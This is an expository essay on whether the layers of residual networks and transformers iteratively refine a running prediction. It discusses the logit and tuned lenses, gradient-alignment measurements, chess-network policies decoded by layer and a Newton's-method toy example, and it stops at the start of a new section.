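# Iterative refinement across the layers of residual networks and transformers

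## What does it mean for a network's layers to refine an estimate?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies a fairly simple function to the numbers it receives, and training sets the function's adjustable parameters, called weights. A forward pass computes the output from the input with the trained weights held fixed, and a network's depth is the number of layers in that computation. In residual networks, an image-recognition design from 2015, and in transformers, the design behind large language models, each layer computes a change and adds it to a running state. Iterative inference is the hypothesis that these successive changes improve one running prediction, roughly as a numerical method improves a first guess.

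Depth has a different purpose in an older account, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton give in *Deep Learning*. They describe networks of many layers as learning "representations of data with multiple levels of abstraction". Zeiler and Fergus (2013) illustrated this account in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, on 1.3 million labelled photographs. For a given filter, they took the nine strongest responses, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to recover the pattern of pixels responsible. Filters in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colour, and filters in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 filters responded to patterns from particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs,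 and layer 5 filters to whole objects in many poses. If depth works like this, each layer replaces the description it receives with a more abstract one, so an intermediate state such as a map of edges is not a rough guess at the answer "dog".

The rival account is that a run of layers improves a single description. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) named this idea in the title of their paper, *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) apply it to language models. They describe the state inside the network as, in effect, a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), which each layer updates a little.

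Both accounts could hold for the same network, which might build new descriptions in its early layers and refine the last of them in later layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, describes iterative inference as compatible with the circuit hypothesis, on which individual components do specialised jobs. Descriptions of language models also combine the two. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) recounts a finding of four phases in order of depth: detokenization (joining word fragments into meaningful units), feature engineering, the gathering of candidate next tokens, and the suppression of irrelevant features. Gathering candidates and sharpening the choice among them looks like refinement, but feature engineering doesn't particularly.

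### The residual block

The additive design was originally meant to help train deeper networks, not to refine an estimate. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while an 18-layer one misclassified 27.94%. The deeper network's training error was also higher, which rules out overfitting. Yet it could have matched the shallower network by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. This suggested that training has trouble making a stack of nonlinear layers leave its input unchanged.

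Their remedy was to make doing nothing easy. If some layers ought to compute a function H(x), let them compute only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and add x back afterwards. A layer, or short stack of layers, that adds its output to its input in this way is a residual block:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

Block l computes a function F_l of its input state h(l) and adds the result to h(l), so when F_l is zero the state passes through unchanged. With such blocks, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. Kaiming He and colleagues credited their success in a related object-detection contest to "our extremely deep representations". That phrase reflects the older view that layers build successive representations, although the refinement view takes its equation from the same paper.

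He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, then wrote out what happens over many blocks. Provided that nothing except addition acts on the running state, the state after L blocks is

h(L) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + F_1(h(1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h(L−1)),

a starting state plus a sum of updates. (A plain network, leaving its nonlinearities aside, multiplies its input by one matrix after another.) The condition fails at the few blocks that change the size of the state, two or three per network in the designs they studied.

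Transformers use the same arithmetic. An embedding turns each token into a vector, each layer adds an update to it, and a final linear map, the unembedding, turns the result into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer applies a linear map to the residual stream and computes its update from the result. Attention layers bring in information from other token positions, while the small networks between them, called MLPs, work on each position separately.

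Every residual network updates a state step by step, so this alone is not evidence of iterative inference. Any sequence of equally sized states fits the formula if F_l is defined as the difference between the next state and the present one. Even a block that outputs −h(l) plus something new, and so replaces the state entirely, is a residual block. The updates may also be largely unrelated messages rather than successive refinements of one estimate. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, in which layers can write to separate subspaces and so pass different messages to different later layers. They also saw hints that some components delete what earlier ones wrote.

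### Loss, gradient and repetition

Judging whether one estimate is better than another requires a measure, usually the loss, which is a number that is high when the output is far from the right answer. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each of those numbers changes, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training adjusts the weights by taking such steps over many examples.

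One can also hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the running state. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, build their definition of refinement on it: a block refines when its update moves the state down the loss surface. For a small update,

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∂L/∂h,

and a negative product on the right means that the loss falls. The block does not compute this gradient as it runs. It couldn't, since the right answer isn't available during a forward pass. Any agreement between the updates and the downhill direction has to come from what training left in the weights.

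In an ordinary residual network, each block has its own weights, so F_1 and F_2 are different functions. Under weight tying, every block uses the same weights, so the network applies one function repeatedly. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, showed that a weight-tied residual network is exactly a recurrent network. In dynamical systems terms, it is time-invariant, meaning that its update rule stays the same at every step. Jastrzębski and colleagues hold that a truly iterative procedure must apply the same function each time, which ordinary residual networks do not do.

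When a network repeats the same update, we can ask where its state ends up. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, which for a residual update means F(z) = 0. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which repeated updates lead to it. Liao and Poggio describe networks that receive their input only once, as the starting state. If such a network had a single fixed point and every state lay in its basin, then with enough repetitions every image would end in the same place and get the same label. A useful network therefore needs either many end states or the input x at every step. In the second case, the fixed point satisfies z = f(z, x) and changes with x.

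### The square root of 2, computed twice

Newton's method for the square root of 2 takes a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Written as a residual update, that is

x → x + F(x), with F(x) = (2 − x²) / (2x).

This is a weight-tied residual network whose state is one number. Its fixed points are √2 and −√2, where F is zero. Every positive start converges to √2 and every negative start to −√2, so the positive numbers and the negative numbers are the two basins. The update is undefined at zero.

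A second network has three layers, each with its own weights. The layers add constants to the state regardless of its value: 0.5, then −0.08333, then −0.00245.

| State after | Newton, from 1 | Constants, from 1 | Newton, from 3 | Constants, from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| layer 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8333 | 3.5 |
| layer 2 | 1.41667 | 1.41667 | 1.4621 | 3.41667 |
| layer 3 | 1.41422 | 1.41422 | 1.4150 | 3.41422 |

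Starting from 1, the network that applies Newton's method for √2 and the network that adds fixed constants pass through the same states, so those states can't distinguish them. Starting from 3, Newton's method needs one more step to reach 1.4142, while the other network ends at 3.414 because its constants are the differences between successive states on Newton's path from 1. Adding the constants keeps the paths from 1 and 3 exactly 2 apart, while Newton's method shrinks the gap to 0.33, then 0.045, then 0.0008. For any two starts above 1, each Newton step at least halves the gap.

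The constant-adding network is an extreme case, because trained blocks do compute their updates from the state. But training selects for correct outputs on the inputs that occur, so a trained layer's function could still be right only for the states that normally reach it. A smooth approach to the answer on ordinary inputs does not rule this out.

### Four properties

"Refinement" can then mean at least four things:

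1. The readable estimate improves. Decode the state after each layer into an answer, and later answers are better.
2. Each step lowers a loss.
3. The process corrects disturbances. Push the state off its path, and later steps bring it back.
4. The state settles if the process runs on past its usual number of steps.

Starting from 1, the constant-adding network improves its estimate at every layer, with errors of 0.414, 0.086, 0.0025 and about 0.000002. It also lowers the loss (x² − 2)² at every layer, from 1 to 0.0625 to 0.00005 to nearly 0. But it does not correct disturbances. If we add 0.1 to the state after the first layer, Newton's method still finishes at 1.41425, whereas the constant-adding network finishes at 1.51422, with the whole 0.1 intact. It also does not settle. If we repeat its last layer, the state drops by 0.00245 each time and passes zero within 600 steps, while Newton's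 method stays at 1.41421.

A process can also correct and settle even though its estimate gets worse for a while. When Newton's method for √2 starts at 0.1, the first step lands on 10.05 and raises the same loss from about 4 to about 9,800. After three steps the state is 2.757, still slightly further from √2 than at the start, and it takes seven steps to reach 1.4142. A network with only three layers would therefore stop with a worse estimate than it started with. The first step does point downhill, because the product of the update and the slope of the loss is −2(x² − 2)², which is negative everywhere except at the two roots. The loss rises because the step is too long for the small-update formula to apply.

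Each property needs its own kind of evidence. Testing for a readable estimate requires a readout, which decodes a middle layer's state into output probabilities. Belrose and colleagues trained a readout for each layer of language models with up to 20 billion parameters, and found that the decoded predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final output. But the choice of readout matters a good deal. In the six tabular models that Balef and colleagues studied, accuracy jumped suddenly partway through the layers when they used the model's own final decoder, while decoders trained separately for each layer did well from early on.

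Whether an update lowers the loss depends on its direction and size, and checking this requires the correct labels. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between each block's update and the gradient of the loss in four residual networks that classify small images. Every block's update pointed downhill, most strongly in the later blocks, where the updates were also small enough for their direction to predict whether the loss falls.

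Testing whether layers correct errors requires an intervention, such as deleting a layer, and the result is easy to misread. Deleting the third layer of the constant-adding network raises the error only to 0.00245, but that is because the deleted update was small. No layer in that network corrects errors. Deleting the second layer is more informative, because the constant-adding network then misses by 0.083, while Newton's method with one step removed misses by 0.0025. The test is whether the later layers change their own updates to make up for the loss. Balef and colleagues cite such self-repair in language models as support for iterative inference. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system also requires recovery from disturbance, across a whole basin of starting states.

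Settling is the hardest to test in an ordinary network, because no layer follows the last one and an experimenter has to choose something to repeat. Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the last block of a 110-layer network for 20 extra steps, and the activations exploded until they scaled down the block's output. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent accuracy gains from re-applying a range of layers in frozen models, but the method also interpolates between states to keep the path stable. Stability that comes from such additions is weak evidence that the network settles by itself. Balef and colleagues instead trained a single layer as a loop from the start. It performed comparably to a six-layer model using only 20% as many parameters, so one repeated operation can do the same job. That doesn't show that the six-layer model works by repetition,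 or that the loop would hold its answer if it ran for longer.

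## Do the middle layers already hold a rough version of the final answer?

The easiest kind of refinement to look for is an estimate of the final answer that can be read from the intermediate layers and improves with depth. The simplest way to read it is with the model's own decoder. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, ends with a normalization step and the unembedding, which produces scores called logits for the 50,257 possible tokens. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied those two steps to the states after earlier layers and called the method the logit lens.

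### The logit lens

Belrose and colleagues write the method out as follows. The final logits depend on the state h(l) that enters layer l and on all the updates still to come:

logits = LayerNorm[h(l) + F_l(h(l)) + … + F_(L−1)(h(L−1))] W_U

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm[h(l)] W_U

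A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The lens therefore gives the output the model would produce if its remaining layers added nothing.

In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest decoded guesses are sometimes nonsense and sometimes roughly the right kind of word. By the middle layers there is usually what nostalgebraist calls a "pretty good guess". One test text was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, a later model. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it first gave "million" and later a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The guesses approach the model's final output, which can be wrong.

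A network could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its state at every layer, and the logit lens would give gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why trained transformers don't do this. Residual connections pass the state along unchanged by default, so a given direction tends to keep its meaning. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which penalizes many small changes less than one large change. If we treat the size of a layer's weights as the size of the change it makes, the penalty for a change of size 1 is 1 when a single layer makes it, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 when ten layers share it equally. If this explanation is right, gradual change is partly a by-product of weight decay and would appear whether or not later layers respond to the errors of earlier ones.

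The lens also works much worse on some other open models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended form that keeps the model's last layer in place. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias in the logit lens. They averaged the probability the lens gives each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. An unbiased lens would score zero. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, on geometric average, the lens gives tokens that are likely in the model's output one sixteenth of the probability the model gives them. For comparison, Pythia 160M and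 Pythia 12B, which belong to one family but differ 75-fold in size, are 0.0068 bits apart.

If we know the direction of such a bias, we can predict how the lens's probabilities will change at later layers without looking at those layers. Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't interpret the sequence of decoded guesses as a belief that changes in response to new evidence. Some of the apparent refinement happens only because the decoder is better suited to the states of later layers.

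### A decoder trained for each layer

The tuned lens fixes two faults in the formula. First, the remaining updates may have an average well away from zero, and the model may rely on that average as a constant offset. Second, the same direction can mean different things at different depths. In Pythia 12B, the further apart two layers were, the less alike were the patterns of variation in their states. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned offset vector b_l and a learned matrix A_l for each layer:

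TunedLens_l(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

Training the tuned lens involves running the frozen model on text and adjusting each layer's matrix A_l and vector b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. A_l starts as the identity and b_l as zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps. Because the target is the model's own output and not the true next token, training doesn't push the lens to learn things that the model hasn't learned.

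The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and consistently lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 is the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens's perplexity fell with depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B. A lens fitted to one layer usually performed only modestly worse on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the state's format changes slowly. Removing from the state the directions that most affected the lens also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately, so the lens doesn't rely mainly on features that the model ignores.

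Part of the smooth fall comes from the method, though. The target at every layer is the final output, so A_l and b_l can do some of the later layers' computation. The constant-adding network in the square-root example is an extreme case. It always adds 0.41422 to its starting state, so a tuned lens with A = 1 and b = 0.41422 would give the exact final output before any layer had run, when the state is just the number 1. In real language models the lens can't do this, as the high perplexity at early layers shows. But the closer a layer is to the end, the less the lens has to supply, so we should expect the gap to narrow somewhat in almost any deep network. A fitted readout measures how much of the final output a linear map can predict from a state, and a state can be predictive in this way without being a draft of the output.

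### Idioms and multiple choice

One way around this problem is to use the unfitted lens on a model where it works well and measure the loss against the right answer. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) did this with the 48-layer GPT-2 XL in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*. They gave the model 330 English idioms with the last word missing, instructed it to complete each phrase, and decoded the state after every layer. The median loss against the true last word fell almost monotonically through the network. This held both for idioms the model got right and for those it got wrong, although in the wrong cases the state never came close to the true word.

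The result supports the hypothesis, but it comes from one old model on one simple task. The median is also a limited guide to any single input, since the loss could rise partway through many individual runs without the median rising.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found a more abrupt pattern in newer models. They gave four language models, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, and used the logit lens to rank the four option labels after every layer. They call the layer where the model's final choice rises most in average rank the "hard decision layer".

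Qwen's largest jump in accuracy came at layer 25 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, its accuracy was 0.26 just before that layer, which is about chance, and 0.87 just after it, while the final output scored 0.86. Llama's accuracy changed more after the jump. On the science dataset QASC, it went from 0.28 to 0.59 at layer 18 of 32 and then rose to 0.74. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's largest jump came at layer 23, after which accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.32. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on these tasks raised their accuracy but did not move the jump.

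I wouldn't read this as the layer where the model computes its answer. Any series of ranks has a largest jump, so every model will have such a layer, and only the size of the jump is informative. More importantly, the lens shows when the option's *label* becomes readable. A model might compute the content of an answer earlier and attach the letter later, which would fit the finding that the jump was sharper for letters and ordinary numerals than for roman numerals. The jump may also depend on the choice of decoder, as it did in Balef and colleagues' tabular models.

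### Do uncertain cases settle later?

Brothers and colleagues suggest that how quickly a state converges reflects the model's uncertainty, but their clearest numbers are for the last layer. They computed the final output's loss against the model's own top-ranked token. This loss is low when the model is confident. It averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones, and a randomly chosen correct completion had a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 92% of the time. These results show that wrong answers come with less confident outputs, at least on idioms, but not that they settle at a later layer.

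There is some evidence that harder predictions settle in later layers. Belrose and colleagues found that examples that take more training steps to learn also tend to be classified in later layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe earlier work in which the first token of a factual answer used more layers than the tokens that followed naturally from it. Their own results are mixed. If harder questions settled later, the jump should move deeper on harder datasets. Llama's moves from layer 18 on the other three datasets to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, and Granite's moves by one layer. Qwen's stays at layer 25, even though its final accuracy is 0.86 on CommonsenseQA and 0.41 on SuperGPQA. These are averages over whole datasets, so they could hide differences between individual questions.

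### The policies inside a chess network

Chess allows a better test because one can measure a move's quality independently of the network's final output. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the network also plays strongly without the search. The network's policy head turns the state after the last layer into a probability for every legal move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with 15 transformer layers, numbered 0 to 14, and decoded a policy after each one.

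Leela's layers normalize the state after every addition, so the usual logit lens doesn't apply directly. Sandmann and colleagues instead set the updates of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps in between, and passed the result to Leela's own policy head, with no fitted parameters. They then played the 16 policies (one from the input and one from each layer) against one another for 400 games per pair, always taking the most probable move. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten out of every eleven game points. It also gives the probability of the winning move in two puzzles, a queen capture in puzzle A and a knight check in puzzle B.

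| State after | Elo | Puzzle A, winning move | Puzzle B, winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 351 | under 1% | 7% |
| layer 0 | 609 | 46% | under 1% |
| layer 1 | 655 | 49% | under 1% |
| layer 2 | 730 | 47% | 2% |
| layer 3 | 832 | 45% | 8% |
| layer 4 | 908 | 48% | under 1% |
| layer 5 | 993 | 66% | 15% |
| layer 6 | 997 | 48% | 27% |
| layer 7 | 1028 | 53% | 27% |
| layer 8 | 1030 | 52% | 20% |
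| layer 9 | 1055 | 56% | 19% |
| layer 10 | 1082 | 59% | 25% |
| layer 11 | 1117 | 60% | 39% |
| layer 12 | 1356 | 88% | 28% |
| layer 13 | 1670 | 31% | 49% |
| layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 6% | 88% |

Each layer's policy has a higher rating than the previous layer's, but the gains are very uneven. The rating rises by 642 points from the input to layer 5 and by only 124 over the next six layers. The last three layers add 1,151 points, 60% of the total gain. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the same policies as bots on the online chess site Lichess, the ratings followed the same overall pattern, with some reversals between neighbouring layers.

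Accuracy on 10,000 chess puzzles also rose with depth at every level of difficulty. Early and middle layers solved some of the simpler puzzles but did poorly on the harder ones, where the last layers brought the largest gains. Apart from the plateau in the middle, the results so far match what iterative inference predicts.

However, the full network gets some puzzles wrong that a middle layer's policy solves. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and they found them in every other Leela network they checked. Because of them, more puzzles are solvable by at least one layer than by the last layer.

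Puzzle A is one of them. The queen capture wins by force, and Stockfish, a strong chess engine, rates every other legal move as leaving that side more than four pawns behind. The capture is the top move after every layer from 0 to 13 and reaches 88% probability after layer 12, but the final output gives it 6% and gives 37% to a quiet queen move. Yet when the network evaluates the positions that follow each move, its value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, gives a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and at most 0.3% after any alternative.

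The high probability in the early layers is weak evidence of calculation. After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, so the decoded policy probably reflects little more than a general tendency towards captures. That tendency can't explain the policy by layer 12, when the other three captures together have about 6%. Sandmann and colleagues interpret such cases as the network computing a solution and then overriding it with a learned preference for safe moves, which is correct on average. When the full engine plays, Leela's search corrects many of these errors.

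The model solves Puzzle B, but its top move changes between layers. The correct move, a knight check, is the top move after layer 6. A queen check that loses the queen overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move has 52% probability after layer 12. The knight check finishes at 88%.

These reversals also appear in aggregate. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of moves with the final ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, when it rose sharply. Yet the middle layers' policies were about as concentrated as the final one, but on different moves. In three GPT-2 models, the same measure for tokens rose almost linearly with depth. The difference could come from chess or from Leela's unusual normalization, and no Leela network with the more common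 arrangement exists to test this.

The choice of readout matters here too. A tuned lens learns to reproduce the final output, so its training penalizes disagreement with it, the defining feature of a forgotten puzzle. If the middle layers of language models often held a correct answer that later layers overrode, a tuned lens would tend to understate this. An unfitted decoder, by contrast, may misread the middle layers and make them look worse than they are. That could explain some of the low ratings up to layer 11, but it is hard to see how a misreading would give the one winning move 88%.

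### States that serve later tokens

Another problem with judging a language model's state by its next-token prediction is that the state must also carry information that attention layers at later positions will need. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. At the second occurrence the model correctly predicts "plasma", but the lens shows this prediction only in the very last layers, even though the pattern is obvious from the input. At the first occurrence, the lens still ranks "plasma" unusually high well after the input layer, which may be how the word stays available for copying. This makes the state slightly worse at predicting the next word but more useful for predicting later text.

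An update that fails to improve the decoded prediction may therefore still help predict a later token, a benefit that the loss on the next token doesn't measure. The chess network's states also serve several purposes, since they feed the policy head, the value head and a third head that estimates how many moves remain.

Decoding also can't distinguish correcting earlier errors from adding new information. Puzzle B looks like correction, because the losing queen check leads at layer 10 and the winning knight check leads at the end. But other work on Leela has found an attention head in layer 12 that brings in information about future moves, so the last layers may be adding something that was not available before, and they might have added it even if the knight check had led all along. Telling these apart requires an intervention, such as strengthening the queen check at layer 10 and seeing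 whether later updates oppose it.

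## Does each residual block move the representation down the loss gradient?

Decoding a state shows the prediction it would support, but little about the update that produced it. Jastrzębski and colleagues studied the updates and argue that training favours those that point down the loss surface.

### The first-order argument

Write ℓ(h) for the loss that results from feeding a state h straight into the network's final classifier. The full network's loss is then ℓ(h(L)). The small-update formula, applied to the last block, gives

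ℓ(h(L)) ≈ ℓ(h(L−1)) + F_(L−1)(h(L−1)) · ∇ℓ(h(L−1)).

The first term on the right is again the loss at some state, and that state is an earlier state plus an update. Jastrzębski and colleagues expand it in the same way, block by block, back to a state h(i):

ℓ(h(L)) ≈ ℓ(h(i)) + Σ F_j(h(j)) · ∇ℓ(h(j)), summing over blocks j = i to L−1.

Training lowers the loss on the left side, and one way to do this is to make the dot products in the sum negative. Each block's update then has a component in the direction opposite to the gradient.

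Even the constant-adding network from the square-root example meets this condition, although its layers ignore the state. At the starting value of 1, the loss (x² − 2)² has a slope of −4 and the first update is 0.5, so their product is −2. The products at the next two layers are also negative, at −0.125 and about −0.0001. The formula gives a total fall in loss of 2.125, but the actual fall is 1 because the first update is too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

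If a run of blocks lowers the loss through small updates, the dot products of those updates with the loss gradient must add up to a negative number, whatever the blocks compute. A negative average is therefore almost guaranteed. Experiments can still test whether nearly every block lowers the loss or a few account for all of the decrease while others raise it, and whether the pattern holds on images outside the training set.

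It is also somewhat ambiguous which gradient to use. In the derivation, ∇ℓ(h(j)) is the direct gradient, meaning the slope of the loss as if the network stopped at state j. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training, gives the sensitivity of the *final* loss to h(j), which *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes as the gradient at the last layer carried back through every remaining block.

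The two can even differ in sign. In the constant-adding network, later layers pass any change in the state through unaltered, so the backpropagated slope at the start equals the slope at the end. That slope is almost zero, but slightly positive because the final state is just above √2. By this measure, the first update points very slightly uphill, even though it makes most of the progress toward √2.

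The same holds more generally. Once training has fully converged, scaling a block's output up or down can't lower the average training loss, so the average product of the update with the backpropagated gradient at the block's output must be zero, apart from a small negative contribution from weight decay. A negative product with the backpropagated gradient therefore suggests that a larger update in the same direction would lower the loss. A negative product with the direct gradient suggests that the update improves the prediction readable at that point, which is closer to what refinement means.

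Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked the cosine during training using the direct gradient, which they computed by attaching the final classifier to each state in a network's last stage. The classifier doesn't fit the states of earlier stages, which differ in size, so the cosines they report for those stages presumably come from backpropagation.

### Four image classifiers

They trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main measurements on the 100-class CIFAR-100. The networks differ in how much the state changes format across the layers.

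| Network | Residual blocks | Filters per layer | Between stages | Early updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 3 stages of 18 | 16, 32, 64 | extra convolution | moderate |
| Single-representation | 10 | 100 | no stages | up to twice the size of the state |
| Average-pooling | 3 groups of 10 | 150 | 2 × 2 averaging | up to twice the size of the state |
| Wide | 3 stages of 4 | 160, 320, 640 | extra convolution | moderate |

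The cosine between each block's update and the loss gradient at its input showed a downhill pattern across all blocks, on both training and validation images. The pattern was clearest in the later blocks of the two deeper networks. At the last block of ResNet-110, the average cosine was around −0.1.

The first-order argument requires small updates, but the early blocks of two of the networks make very large ones. An update twice as long as the state more or less replaces it. Removing one of the first few blocks from those networks, especially the very first, also ruined their accuracy, while removing most later blocks had little effect. ResNet-110 and the wide network had smaller early updates and lost less accuracy when any single block was removed. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute this to the extra convolutions between stages, which change the representation so that the residual blocks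 don't have to. They conclude that a residual network builds new representations in its first blocks (or in those convolutions) and refines them afterwards.

When the final classifier was attached after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually with depth. This is better evidence for refinement than the cosine between a block's output and the loss gradient, because accuracy measures the improvement directly.

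### How small is a cosine of −0.1?

The squared cosine between an update and the gradient is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the gradient. At a cosine of −0.1, this share is 1%, and the other 99% is perpendicular to the gradient. To first order, an update one tenth as long, pointing directly against the gradient, would lower the loss by the same amount.

The sideways part of an update also makes the first-order estimate less reliable. Suppose an update has length s and a cosine of −0.1 with a gradient of length G, and the loss curves upward along the update at rate κ. The loss changes by about −0.1sG + κs²/2, so it falls only if s is below 0.2G/κ. With the same curvature, an update pointed exactly against the gradient would lower the loss at any length below 2G/κ, a limit ten times as large.

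A cosine of −0.1 can also be compared with what chance would produce. In the last stage of ResNet-110, a state has 64 channels of 8 × 8 positions, or 4,096 numbers. Two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 in magnitude, so −0.1 is about six times the typical chance value. But trained networks don't produce random vectors. A ten-class classifier confines its gradients to relatively few directions, and if updates and gradients both effectively occupied only 100 dimensions, chance cosines would be around 0.1. The consistent sign is harder to explain by chance, since unrelated vectors would agree with the gradient as often as they opposed it.

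The size of a cosine also depends on the units in which the network stores its state. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 0) and the update is (1, 10). Their dot product is −1 and their cosine is about −0.1. If the network instead stores the second number at a tenth of its former scale, with later layers adjusted to match, the update becomes (1, 1) and the cosine becomes −0.71. The network still computes the same function, and the dot product is still −1. Such a change would do no harm in these four networks, because every block begins with batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard spread. The sign of the cosine is therefore more meaningful than its size.

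### The same measurement in a language model

Belrose and colleagues point out that the argument applies to any network with residual connections. They repeated the experiment on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient.

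The baseline was 250 random Gaussian vectors with 8,388,608 entries each, the size of the model's state over a chunk of text (4,096 numbers for each of 2,048 tokens). The 5th percentile of the cosines between pairs of these vectors was −0.0006, and virtually all the measured cosines were below it.

The 95% refers to chunks of 2,048 tokens, not to individual tokens. If the cosine for a single token averaged −0.001, with random scatter of 0.016 around that, about 53% of tokens would have a negative cosine. Averaging over a chunk cancels most of this scatter, so more than 99% of chunks would have a negative cosine. The measured cosines are mostly larger than in this example, but the result is still compatible with many individual tokens having updates that point up the loss gradient. As with the image classifiers, Gaussian vectors are a weak null. Pairing one chunk's updates with another chunk's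 gradients would be a stricter null, because both would keep the structure that training gives them.

The first-order argument is accurate only when a block's update is small, and later measurements suggest that update size varies across a transformer's layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the first and last layers of language models change the length of the state a lot, while the middle layers change it little. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, cite measurements in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 in which layers in the second half make much smaller updates than layers in the first half. So the expansion is probably most reliable in the middle and later layers and least reliable in the very first and last.

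Gahtan and colleagues also compared the states of sixteen language models with an idealized case in which each layer's update is unrelated to the others. In fifteen of the models, states at different depths were more alike than in that case. Through further comparisons, they attributed most of the difference to correlated updates. Repeated steps down a slowly changing loss gradient would produce such correlations, but so would layers that keep adding the same information. Their similarity measure also ignores rotations of the state, so it can't show whether updates point in any particular direction. Neighbouring layers can even oppose each other (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026).

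### The gradient depends on a label the network doesn't have

Backpropagation starts by comparing the output with a desired target. In *Reversed Attention*, Katz and Wolf (2024) give GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", set "Florence" as the target, and follow the error signal back through the attention layers. With "Paris" as the target, the error signal would be different but the forward pass would be the same, so no block's update can follow the true gradient for both targets.

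Moving the representation exactly against the loss gradient would in effect be a training step. Jastrzębski and colleagues show this for a first layer h = Wx + b. One step of gradient descent on W and b, with learning rate η, moves h by −η(‖x‖² + 1)g, where g is the gradient of the loss at h. Computing g requires the label, which is available during training.

A block can move the representation against the expected gradient given the current state. For a classifier that ends in a softmax, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Averaged over all inputs that lead to the same state, the gradient is p − q, where q is the list of actual frequencies of the answers among those inputs. If the decoded prediction p already matches q, the expected gradient is zero, and no update based on that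 state alone can point downhill on average.

To align with the gradient, a block must therefore use information that the classifier can't yet extract from the state or, in an attention layer, bring in information from other positions. This makes it harder to distinguish refining an estimate from adding new information to it. It also helps explain why training images are a poor test of the idea, since the trained weights already contain a good deal of information about those images' labels.

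### Lowering the loss without following the gradient

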